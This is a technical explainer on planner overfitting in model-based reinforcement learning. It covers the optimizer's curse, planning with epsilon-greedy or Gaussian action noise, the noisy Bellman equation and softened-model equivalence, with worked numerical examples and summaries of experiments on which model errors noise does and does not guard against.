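# Planning with built-in action noise when the learned model is inaccurate

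## Plans fitted to a model's errors

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. Some agents learn a model of their environment and use it to choose a plan. If the model is wrong in places, the plan that scores best in it often does so because of the errors, and does worse in the real environment. This problem is called planner overfitting. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) proposed planning with action noise as a remedy. The agent considers only plans that include some random moves, in the hope that few of them can depend closely on the model's errors.

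### Decision processes and learned models

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. At each step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The discount factor gives a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight of $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters.

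A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Its value from a state $s$ is the discounted reward it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. If the agent knows $T$, and the problem is small, finding one is routine. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards satisfies the Bellman equation,

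$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

and a computer can solve it by starting from any guess and substituting the right-hand side repeatedly (value iteration). The optimal policy takes the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state.

In most applications nobody knows $T$. The basic recipe in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) is to run some initial policy, record the transitions, fit a model $\hat{T}$ to them, and then plan in that model. With few states, the fitting can be simple counting. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ twenty times and landed in $s'$ on five of them, $\hat{T}$ gives $s'$ a probability of 0.25. In larger problems a neural network predicts the next state.

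Certainty-equivalent planning computes the best policy for $\hat{T}$ as if $\hat{T}$ were true. Write $M$ for the real environment and $\hat{M}$ for the copy of it that has $\hat{T}$ in place of $T$. Every policy then has two values, a real one, $V_M$, and a predicted one, $V_{\hat{M}}$, and the planner has access only to the prediction. The planning loss is

$$V_M^{\pi^*} - V_M^{\hat{\pi}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the real environment and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy the planner chose. Both terms are real values. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, take the largest such difference over all starting states, whereas Arumugam and colleagues average over states with fixed weights. The choice matters little for what follows.

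The last definition is the ε-greedy policy, which takes its preferred action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise draws an action uniformly at random, where ε is the noise rate. Since the random draw can also land on the preferred action, that action has a total probability of $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/|A|$, and each other action has $\varepsilon/|A|$. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the preferred action has probability 0.85 and each of the others has 0.05. Reinforcement learning has long used such policies for exploration, so that an agent keeps trying actions it currently estimates to be poor. This differs from using them inside the planner after the agent has finished collecting data.

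### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an agent has tried each of 32 doors five times, and every door actually opens on half of all tries. The chance that a given door opened all five times is 1/32, so on average one of the 32 did. The model assigns such a door an opening probability of 1, and a certainty-equivalent planner sends the agent through it. The estimate for any door picked in advance is right on average, but a search for the best door selects the one whose opening probability is most overestimated.

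The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Take ten plans, each with a real value of 0, and let the model's prediction for each be off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner takes the plan with the highest prediction. That prediction averages about 1.54, and the plan is still worth 0. With two plans the average is 0.56, with three 0.85, with four 1.03, so each further plan adds something but less than the one before. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler published these figures in 2006 and called the effect the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces them along with a short proof that the effect is general. Let $v_i$ be the real value of plan $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ its predicted value, let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest prediction and $i'$ the plan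 that is really best. Then

$$\hat{v}_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat{v}_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat{v}_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than $i'$, and the second because no plan has a higher predicted value than $i^*$. If the prediction for each fixed plan is right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the prediction for $i^*$ is on average either exact or too high. In an MDP that condition holds only roughly, because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. Even if $\hat{T}$ is right on average, the values computed from it can be somewhat off on average.

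Disappointment does not always mean a planning loss, though. In the ten-plan example the loss is zero because all the plans are worth the same. Loss appears once the real values differ and the errors change the order. Smith and Winkler also worked through three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with errors of standard deviation 1. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the disappointment figures for this case, which were much too low in the original article. At $\Delta = 1$ the best-looking option is the best 73 percent of the time, and its predicted value is too high by 0.54 on average. A wrong choice loses at least 1 in value, so the average loss is at least 0.27. Larger real differences between plans make the choice more reliable, even with a poor model. At $\Delta = 3$ the choice is right 98 percent of the time and the average disappointment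 drops to 0.07.

Real planning problems have far more candidate plans than these toy cases, which makes the chosen plan's value more likely to be overestimated. An MDP with 10 states and 2 actions already has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies that assign one action to each state. But plans that pass through the same states share the same errors, which reduces this effect, and an error that raises all predictions equally gives no plan an advantage. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each either too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen option's estimate is too high 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent, and 50 percent of the time if they always coincide.

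Errors also differ in size from plan to plan, and searching for a high score draws the agent toward states where it has the least data. This is probably the most serious part of the problem for an agent with patchy data. Suppose one of the ten worthless plans runs through states the agent has hardly visited, so its prediction error has a standard deviation of 3, while the other nine plans' errors still have a standard deviation of 1. That plan now has the highest predicted score about 31 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

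More recent work often calls this failure "model exploitation". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the phrase to papers from 2018 and 2019, notes its overlap with planner overfitting, and defines it exactly. Two transition models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a task, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that $\pi$ has the higher value under one model and $\pi'$ has the higher value under the other. The paper proves that this holds for practically every wrong model paired with the real environment if the set contains some policy together with all small adjustments of its action probabilities. The only exceptions are models under which all policies rank exactly as they do in the real environment and models under which all policies have the same value.

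The theorem applies to action noise because the set of all policies that give every action a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$ is rich in this sense for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. Requiring some randomness therefore cannot by itself stop a wrong model from misranking policies. The theorem does not cover $\varepsilon$-greedy policies with a single preferred action per state, which form a finite set, but the paper also constructs a finite case with no safe imperfect model. However, the definition counts any reversal, no matter how small the difference in value. A user of the method needs to know how much value is lost to these reversals, and noise could still reduce that loss.

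### The comparison with supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program picks the hypothesis from some class that best fits a set of labelled examples. If the class is large and the examples are few, the best-fitting hypothesis matches chance features of the sample and does badly on new cases. This is called overfitting, and the standard remedy is regularisation, which means restricting the class or penalising its more complicated members. Jiang and colleagues matched each of these elements to a counterpart in planning.

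| Supervised learning | Planning in a learned model |
|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Number of samples behind the transition model |
| Class of hypotheses | Set of policies the planner searches |
| Picking the hypothesis with the lowest training error | Certainty-equivalent planning |
| A setting that limits the class | The discount factor (Jiang and colleagues) or the noise rate (Arumugam and colleagues) |

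If the comparison holds, then as the set of policies grows, the score in the model should keep improving, while the score in the real environment should improve at first and then get worse. Jiang and colleagues found that pattern in small random MDPs when they used the discount factor to vary the set. The comparison also explains why a smaller set can help even if it excludes the policy that is best in the real environment, because it also excludes many policies that would have beaten that one in the model by luck.

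The analogy with overfitting in supervised learning is looser in one respect, because a policy is fitted to a model built from the data, while a supervised hypothesis is fitted to the data directly and can be tested on held-out examples. The model's errors therefore carry over to the policy, including errors that aren't caused by a shortage of samples. For example, a network too small to represent the physics of a task will stay inaccurate however long the agent practises.

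### The Lunar Lander experiment

Arumugam and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated task in which a falling spacecraft must land gently on a target area. The eight state variables are two coordinates, two velocities, the angle and its rate of change, and two flags for whether each leg has touched the ground. The four actions are firing one of three thrusters or none.

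The team first collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps each, about 8 million steps. During this phase, the policy controlling the lander was itself learning by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each to model the lander's dynamics. Finally, they planned by running REINFORCE again, entirely inside the learned model. The policy was a network with one hidden layer, whose width they varied from 1 unit to 2,000. A wider layer can represent more policies, so width roughly measures how large a set of policies the planner searches. Each result was an average over 40 runs.

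Wider policies kept performing better in the learned model, but in the real simulator performance improved only up to a width of about 250 units and then fell.

This is good evidence that planner overfitting also occurs with neural networks, beyond the small tables of states that the theory covers. A lack of samples seems an unlikely cause, since there were 8 million steps of data. The small model network or the narrow range of flights in the data seems more likely, though the experiment did not separate the two. The experiment also used only one task and one learned model, so it doesn't show whether the turning point moves as the model improves. It varied the width of the policy network rather than the action noise, which the same paper tested only on small random MDPs.

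The Lunar Lander experiment is old and the task is now easy, but versions of the problem still occur. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, studied a planner for PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a block into a goal position using camera images. The planner works in a learned world model (a network that predicts how the scene will develop) and improves a sequence of actions through repeated small updates. Chen replayed the same opening moves in 16 situations, allowed 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next planning decision, and used 8 for every later decision. The agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of the 16 situations, respectively. In one situation, the agent succeeded with 4 updates but failed with 8, even though the predicted distance from the goal, which the planner tries to minimize, fell from 19.7 to 10.3.

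That is very little evidence, because both changes occurred in one scene out of eight and the extra updates did not affect success or failure anywhere else. Chen did not establish the cause, and lists an inaccurate model as one candidate among others, such as a poor measure of distance or later decisions. The result does show how the problem can appear in a current system, where the planner's own score does not reveal that the extra updates optimized the wrong thing.

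Arumugam and colleagues propose searching only among ε-greedy policies and scoring each one in the model with its random actions included. A plan that scores well only when every action is carried out exactly as intended then loses much of its predicted advantage, whether that advantage is real or comes from the model's errors. Whether the method is worth using depends on which errors it removes, how much real value is lost with them, how ε is chosen, and whether a shorter horizon, a prior or worst-case planning would work as well with less loss.

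## Planning over policies with random actions

Scoring ε-greedy policies one at a time is hopeless in all but tiny problems. With 20 states and 4 actions there are already about a trillion of them for any given ε. Fortunately, a small change to value iteration finds the best one directly, at nearly the same cost as ordinary planning:

1. Fit the transition model $\hat{T}$ to the data, and the reward function too if nobody knows it.
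2. Fix a noise rate ε.
3. Run value iteration with the equation below in place of the ordinary Bellman equation.
4. In each state, mark the action with the highest value as the preferred one.
5. Let the agent take the preferred actions, usually without the noise. This is how Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use the method.

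### The noisy Bellman equation

The equation for step 3, as Arumugam and colleagues write it but with the learned model filled in, is

$$Q^{\varepsilon}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\left[(1-\varepsilon)\max_{a'} Q^{\varepsilon}(s',a') + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\sum_{a'} Q^{\varepsilon}(s',a')\right].$$

This equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the bracket, which gives the value of the next state. Ordinary planning uses the value of the best action, while noisy planning gives that value weight $1 - \varepsilon$ and the average over all actions weight $\varepsilon$. This lowers a state's value most when only one of its actions is good. For example, if a state's four actions are worth 10, 6, 2 and 2, their average is 5, so at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the state is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$ instead of 10. If the four actions are worth 10,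 10, 10 and 6, the state is worth 9.8.

Repeated substitution works here for the same reason as in ordinary value iteration. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) gives the general condition. Suppose two tables of action values differ by at most $d$ in any entry. Then in every state the best values differ by at most $d$, as do the average values and any fixed mix of best and average. The equation multiplies that mix by $\gamma$, so one round of substitution brings the tables to within $\gamma d$ of each other. Every starting table therefore leads to the same solution. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds cut the initial error by a factor of 100, whatever the noise rate. The argument fails for some other kinds of random policy, including Boltzmann averaging, which weights each action by an exponential function of its value.

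### Why the noise has to be there during planning

The noise has to be included when the policy is computed, rather than added to the ordinary optimal policy afterwards. $Q^*$ gives the right values for an agent that will carry out every later action as intended, which a noisy agent will not do.

Suppose an agent can walk to its goal along a ledge or along a wide path, and both routes take two steps, so discounting affects them equally and can be ignored. On the ledge, one action reaches a goal worth 1 and the other sends the agent over the edge, for 0. On the path, both actions reach a goal worth 0.8. Without noise, the optimal policy takes the ledge. If the agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the ledge is worth $1 - \varepsilon/2$, because half of the random actions there send it over the edge. The path is therefore better when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.4. At $\varepsilon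 = 0.5$, with noise also affecting the choice of route, an agent that prefers the ledge collects 0.7625 on average, while one that prefers the path collects 0.7875.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a similar example with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. Without noise, the better action in one state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If the agent acts at random half the time, these values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action becomes the better one. The first action leads toward a state where a random move can greatly reduce the return.

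The distinction matters even more for an agent that will drop the noise when it acts. Adding noise to a finished plan doesn't change the preferred action in each state, so removing the noise gives back the certainty-equivalent plan, with all its overfitting. The noise can change the plan only if the planner accounts for it when comparing actions.

### The same plan from a softened model

There is a second way to get this plan, which needs no change to the planning software. Leave the value iteration alone and change the model it receives:

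$$T_{\varepsilon}(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\sum_{b}\hat{T}(s' \mid s,b),$$

$$R_{\varepsilon}(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,R(s,a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\sum_{b}R(s,b).$$

This is the softened model. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) calls it a surrogate MDP and writes α for the noise rate. The model moves the randomness from the agent into the environment, so the agent always takes the action it chooses, but the environment sometimes responds as if the agent had taken a different one.

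For a numerical case, let two actions reach state 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Their average is 0.55. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the softened probabilities are

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.83 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.27.$$

The gap between the actions shrinks from 0.7 to 0.56, which is a factor of $1-\varepsilon$.

Both routes give the same plan because they give each policy the same value. For a policy π, let $P^{\pi}$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in the learned model, and $r^{\pi}$ the list of average rewards. The policy's value in every state is then $V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma P^{\pi})^{-1} r^{\pi}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Let $u$ be the policy that acts uniformly at random. In the softened model, π has the matrix $(1-\varepsilon)P^{\pi} + \varepsilon P^{u}$ and the rewards $(1-\varepsilon)r^{\pi}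 + \varepsilon r^{u}$. Following π with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $u$ otherwise in the learned model gives the same matrix and rewards, and therefore the same value. Since this holds for every π, the best policy in the softened model gives the best noisy policy in the learned model.

The proof does not require $u$ to be uniform, so any fixed policy can supply the random actions. The noise rate can also differ from state to state. The equivalence also implies that a single policy is optimal from every starting state, because every ordinary MDP of this kind has such a policy.

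If the reward depends only on the current state, averaging it over actions changes nothing, and softening the transitions is enough. Rathnam and colleagues consider only this case. If the reward depends on the state the agent arrives in, the planner can compute the correct expected reward from the softened transitions. But if the reward depends on the action itself, the planner must soften the rewards too. Otherwise differences in immediate reward keep their full size while differences in future value shrink by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now, and another gives nothing now but leads to a state worth 1.1 more after discounting. The second action is better, with or without noise in the current step. With softened transitions and unsoftened rewards at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the 1.1 shrinks to 0.88 and the planner picks the first action.

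This may have affected the original experiments. Arumugam and colleagues describe replacing only the transition function in their tests on random MDPs, where rewards differed between actions. If they left the rewards unchanged, their planner gave more weight to immediate reward than the noisy Bellman equation does, much as it would with a lower discount factor. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it would have chosen the action with the highest immediate reward.

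The more convenient method depends on the software. The softened model works with any existing MDP solver, but it gives each action the possible next states of every other action, so a model that stores only a few next states per action can grow by up to a factor of $|A|$. The noisy Bellman equation avoids this growth because it uses the original transitions, and it needs only one extra average per state.

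### The action chosen and the action executed

The two routes give the same plan but different action values. $Q^{\varepsilon}(s,a)$ is the value of *executing* $a$ now and being subject to noise from the next step on. The softened model gives the value of *choosing* $a$ now, when a random action may still replace it. In symbols,

$$Q_{\text{chosen}}(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,Q^{\varepsilon}(s,a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\sum_{b}Q^{\varepsilon}(s,b).$$

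The last term is the same for every action in a state, and multiplying by $1-\varepsilon$ does not change the order of the actions, so the action with the highest executed value also has the highest chosen value. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, suppose state 1 is worth 10 after discounting and the alternative is worth 0. The executed values are then 9 and 2, and the chosen values are 8.3 and 2.7. The state's value for the noisy agent is the higher chosen value, 8.3. The maximum of $Q^{\varepsilon}$, which is 9, overestimates it.

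The only exception is $\varepsilon = 1$, where all chosen values in a state are equal. A planner using the softened model then has to break a tie, even though the executed values still rank the actions.

It also follows that noise in the current step never changes which action looks best. Only noise in later steps can, by changing the values of the next states. So in a problem with a single decision, such as the earlier one with 32 doors, planning with ε-greedy noise picks the same action as planning without it.

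Whether an agent learns chosen or executed values makes a practical difference when it learns directly from experience, without a model. Shani and colleagues tried both with neural networks on five Atari video games, at a noise rate of 0.01. To learn chosen values, they only had to record the intended action in the agent's memory instead of the executed one. In Riverraid, the average score during training was 8,602 for the standard algorithm, 8,811 with executed values and 11,476 with chosen values. In Frostbite, the corresponding scores were 1,191, 794 and 1,908. Chosen values scored higher than executed ones in all five games, though by only one point in Breakout. Since both kinds of value lead to the same policy when computed exactly, the differences must come from the learning process. The experiments did not test planning in a wrong model, because the agents had no model.

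### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range, and drawing it uniformly from the whole range would be very disruptive. The usual alternative is to add Gaussian noise to the intended action. The policy picks a mean action $\mu(s)$, and the executed action comes from a normal distribution around it with a fixed standard deviation σ. The planner looks for the best $\mu$. Shani and colleagues define a softened model for this case as well:

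$$R_{\sigma}(s,a) = \int \mathcal{N}(a'; a, \sigma)\,R(s,a')\,da', \qquad T_{\sigma}(s' \mid s,a) = \int \mathcal{N}(a'; a, \sigma)\,\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a')\,da'.$$

$\mathcal{N}(a'; a, \sigma)$ is the probability density of executing $a'$ when the agent intended $a$. Each intended action therefore has the average consequences of the actions near it. The equivalence also holds here, so an ordinary planner in the softened model finds the best mean action for every state, and choosing the mean at random brings no further improvement.

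Gaussian noise mixes each action's value with the values of nearby actions, whereas ε-greedy noise mixes every action's value in a state with the same average. Under Gaussian noise, the value of choosing an action is therefore a smoothed version of the value of executing it. The two can peak at different actions, so the planner must maximise the smoothed value.

Suppose an executed action is worth 10 if it falls in a band 0.1 wide, 8 if it falls in another band 1 wide and far from the first, and 0 otherwise. Without noise, the planner aims for the narrow band. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$, an agent aiming at the centre of the narrow band hits it only about 20 percent of the time, for an average value of 2.0, while aiming at the centre of the wide band gives 7.9. So, unlike ε-greedy noise, Gaussian noise can change the plan even when there is only one decision to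 make.

When the model is a neural network, there is rarely a formula for the integrals. A planner can instead draw several noise values, add each to the intended action, and average the results, as Shani and colleagues do in one of their learning algorithms. With only a few draws, the search may favour an action whose draws happened to come out well, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. The standard deviation of the noise has the units of the action, so a torque and an angle will usually need different values.

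### From exploration to model error

The idea began as a way to handle exploration. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience, updates them as if the agent will always take the best action from the next state on. This assumption is wrong if the agent keeps exploring. According to Littman and Szepesvári, John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, found that agents that never stop exploring learn to perform better if the update rule accounts for their exploration, for example random actions 5 percent of the time.

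Littman and Szepesvári then generalized John's rule. They replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with the best result obtainable from a restricted set of policies, and proved that the corresponding version of Q-learning converges to the best policy in that set. They extended the result to agents that plan in a model they estimate as they go, which is very close to the procedure above.

Sarsa, another algorithm from this period, accounts for exploration without an explicit correction. After moving from $s$ to $s'$, it adjusts the value of the last action toward

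$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $a'$ is the action the agent really takes next, whether preferred or random. Averaged over many visits, that target is the right-hand side of the noisy Bellman equation. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa with a constant ε converges to the solution of that equation for the real environment, and that the resulting policy is the best ε-greedy one. They assumed a table of values, unlimited visits to every state and action, and suitably shrinking adjustments. Their proof builds an alternate MDP with averaged rewards and transitions. For ε-greedy policies this is the softened model, 19 years before Shani and colleagues presented it as new to the best of their knowledge.

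Michael Littman co-wrote the 1996 and 2000 papers and the 2018 paper, in which Arumugam and colleagues gave the equation a new purpose. In the earlier work, the agent's actions really were noisy, so a plan that allowed for the noise described the agent's future correctly. In the 2018 proposal, the noise is included in planning only to guard against model error. The older convergence theorems do not support this use because they hold in the limit of unlimited data, where the learned model is exact and there is no overfitting to prevent.

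## Which model errors noise guards against

Action noise could protect a plan from model errors in two ways. It averages the model's predictions over several actions, which cancels some of the errors that differ between actions. It also lowers the score of plans that need exact actions, whether or not the model is right about them. Neither effect helps with some kinds of error, and in some cases noise makes the choice of plan worse.

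### Averaging over actions

Take a state with four actions whose predicted values all contain errors. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the preferred action has a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, and the errors enter the state's score with the same weights. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.72$$

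times that of a single error. With $|A|$ actions the factor is $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)/|A|}$, so more actions and more noise both reduce it, but never below $1/\sqrt{|A|}$.

This calculation takes the preferred action as given. In practice the planner picks it for its high predicted value, so the optimizer's curse applies. If all four actions have the same true value and the prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction is too high by 1.03 on average, while the mean of the four is right on average. Noisy planning gives the highest prediction a weight of 0.6 and the mean a weight of 0.4, which reduces the overestimate to 0.62. In a poorly explored state, where the errors have a standard deviation of 3, ordinary planning overestimates by 3.09. Noise therefore shrinks the false advantage of the poorly explored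 state over the well explored one from 2.06 to 1.24, and would remove it only at $\varepsilon = 1$.

Noise can also shrink real differences between states. If one state is better than another whichever action the agent takes there, noise keeps the whole difference and reduces the error, so the planner chooses between them more reliably. But if the state is better only because of one action available there, the difference shrinks to 0.7 of its size while the error shrinks to 0.72, and the planner gains nothing.

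If the model is estimated by counting, the errors are independent because each action's estimate uses only its own samples. A neural network uses the same weights to predict the outcome of every action, so its errors are often correlated. If every pair of the four errors has correlation $\rho$, noise multiplies the variance by $\rho + 0.52(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the standard deviation is 0.87 of its value without noise, and at $\rho = 1$ noise does not reduce it.

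### Errors that all actions share

Shared errors seem to be common in large learned models. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) restarted simulators from the same physical state and ran 300 different action sequences. They split each model's prediction error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. Across four families of models and four tasks, the common part was larger in 14 of 16 cases. The sequences came from the last round of a planner's search, so they probably resembled each other, which would make the common part larger than it is for uniformly random actions. The study measured errors in the models' internal representation of the outcome, so its figures don't translate directly into errors in value.

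A shared error is not always harmful, because it may leave the ranking of the plans unchanged. In six of those 14 cases, correcting only the part of the error that differed between plans ranked them better than correcting only the shared part. But when Min and colleagues executed the chosen actions in a separate test, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. A shared error can change the ranking when the planner scores an outcome by its squared distance from a goal, because shifting all outcomes in the same direction can bring some closer to the goal and move others away from it.

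Song and Lee (2026), in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*, separated the effect of sharing an error from the effect of keeping it fixed. They reduced the precision of the numbers inside TD-MPC2, a control system that plans in a learned world model. Its planner scores 512 candidate action sequences and draws new ones near the best, six times per decision. Rounding to the nearest available number always gives the same error for the same input. Random rounding instead goes up or down with probabilities that make the result right on average. Song and Lee tested several versions of random rounding on simulated robot-arm tasks, in 19 combinations of task and precision where rounding to nearest had reduced success.

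| Rounding error | Average drop in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 44.6 |
| Random, same draw for all candidates, fixed for an episode | 50.1 |
| Random, same draw for all candidates, fixed for one decision | 34.9 |
| Random, separate draw for each candidate, new at every model call | 29.2 |
| Random, same draw for all candidates, new at every model call | 4.0 |

A fixed error can make the search drift toward the candidates it favours, and giving each candidate its own error lets some be chosen by luck. The size of the error mattered much less than whether it was fixed or differed between candidates. In one task, using new random draws shared across candidates gave a larger one-step prediction error than rounding to nearest (0.39 against 0.22), but success fell by only 7.8 points, compared with 37.8 for rounding to nearest. New shared draws were less reliable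 on a second set of simulated control tasks, where they removed at least half of the damage in only 5 of 12 cases and made one case worse.

When a learned model makes a wrong prediction for a given state and action, it makes the same one every time. Action noise cannot replace that error with a fresh one, because drawing a new error would require knowing the correct prediction. Noise only changes which predictions enter the score, so averaging works when the errors vary among the actions that the noise mixes.

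It also matters which parts of the state the model gets wrong. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built two models of a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The models' total prediction errors differed by only 1 percent, but the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time with the first and 37 percent with the second. The first was wrong only about details such as a colour and the position of an irrelevant object, while the second was wrong mostly about things the plan depended on. In the same study, models trained on data were systematically wrong about rare events that decided the outcome. If a model fails to predict such an event whichever action the agent takes, averaging over actions will not correct the error.

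### Plans that need exact actions

The second effect does not depend on errors cancelling. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 at the end of a ledge and 7 at the end of a road. The ledge takes three steps, and at each step only one of four actions is right; any slip gives 0. The road takes six steps, and any action will do. There is no discounting, so the length of the road costs nothing. The agent takes the right action on the ledge with probability $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/4 = 1 - 0.75\varepsilon$, so the ledge scores

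$$10\,(1 - 0.75\varepsilon)^3,$$

and the road scores 7 at any noise rate. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the ledge is still ahead with 7.9. At 0.2 it scores 6.1, and at 0.4 only 3.4. The planner switches to the road once ε exceeds about 0.15. (A lower discount factor would push the choice the other way, because the ledge is shorter.)

Shani and colleagues measure this fragility in each state as the value an agent loses by acting at random once and optimally from then on. At the start of the ledge, a random action succeeds a quarter of the time, so the agent keeps an average of 2.5 out of 10 and loses 7.5. The loss is 0 everywhere on the road.

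Whether the switch is a good idea depends on how likely the model is to be right about the ledge, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose the ledge is worth 10 if the model is right and 2 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the probability that it is right. An agent that acts without noise then gets $10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$ on average from the ledge, which is less than the road's 7 only if $p$ is below 0.625. Taking the road gains 2.6 on average at $p = 0.3$ and loses 2.2 at $p = 0.9$. Noisy planning switches at the same noise rate in both cases, because its score depends on how fragile the plan is under the model and not on $p$.

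There is some reason to expect plans that are fragile to action noise to be fragile to model errors too. A plan that needs three exact actions usually relies on three specific predictions. If each is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, all three are right with probability $q^3$, which is below 0.625 once $q$ is below about 0.855. The road depends less on the model predicting each action's effect correctly. The ledge's noisy score equals the score a planner would compute if it assumed that the model fails at each step with probability $0.75\varepsilon$ and that any failure gives 0. The switch at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ corresponds to assuming a failure rate of about 11 percent per step. If the model really fails at about that rate, and the road really is safe, the penalty makes sense. Otherwise the noise rate penalises fragile plans by an arbitrary amount.

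The opposite case is a false prediction that holds whatever actions the agent takes. Suppose the model is right about the ledge but wrong about a second road, where it predicts a reward of 9 for any actions and the real reward is 1. Perhaps the agent has never seen the end of this road and the fitted reward function extrapolates badly. Ordinary planning takes the ledge and collects 10. With ε above about 0.05, noisy planning takes the second road and collects 1, because the noise lowers the ledge's score but not the false reward. This is probably the method's most important limitation, since the planner cannot distinguish a large error covering a whole region of states from a safe and valuable place.

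### Narrow and wide peaks

With Gaussian action noise, the width of a peak in the model's predictions determines how much of it survives. For a single decision with a one-dimensional action, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, describe the smoothing as a convolution of the reward function with the Gaussian, which gives a simple formula for the loss of height. If the reward itself has a bell-shaped peak of height $h$ and width $w$ (its standard deviation), and the noise has standard deviation σ, the peak's smoothed height is

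$$h\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.3$, a false peak of height 10 and width 0.1 drops to 3.2, while a true peak of height 6 and width 1 drops only to 5.7. The planner therefore chooses the true peak, as it would at any $\sigma$ above about 0.135. The effect is stronger when the action has several dimensions and the false peak is narrow in all of them, because noise shrinks the peak by the same factor again for each added dimension. With two dimensions, the false peak drops to 1.0 and the true one to 5.5.

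But the formula doesn't take into account which peak is the true one. A false peak of height 10 and width 1 keeps a height of 9.6 and is still the highest, while a narrow true peak disappears. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) gives a physical example of a narrow true peak. In a two-dimensional model of a drone, two propellers must push equally hard or the drone flips over, so the value of a policy has a sharp spike at the optimum. When a standard learning algorithm with Gaussian action noise started at the optimal policy, performance collapsed after one round of training and never recovered, because the noise had smoothed the spike away. The algorithm learned from the true simulator, so there was no model error for the noise to remove.

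In another experiment from the same paper, noise helped although the simulator was also exact. A one-legged robot had to learn to stand, and tiny changes in its policy had large, irregular effects on the policy's value. Training succeeded with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.5, but not with 0.005 or 5. Moderate noise had smoothed out these irregularities enough for the algorithm to learn. So if planning with noise gives better results with a learned model, the reason may be an easier search rather than protection from the model's errors.

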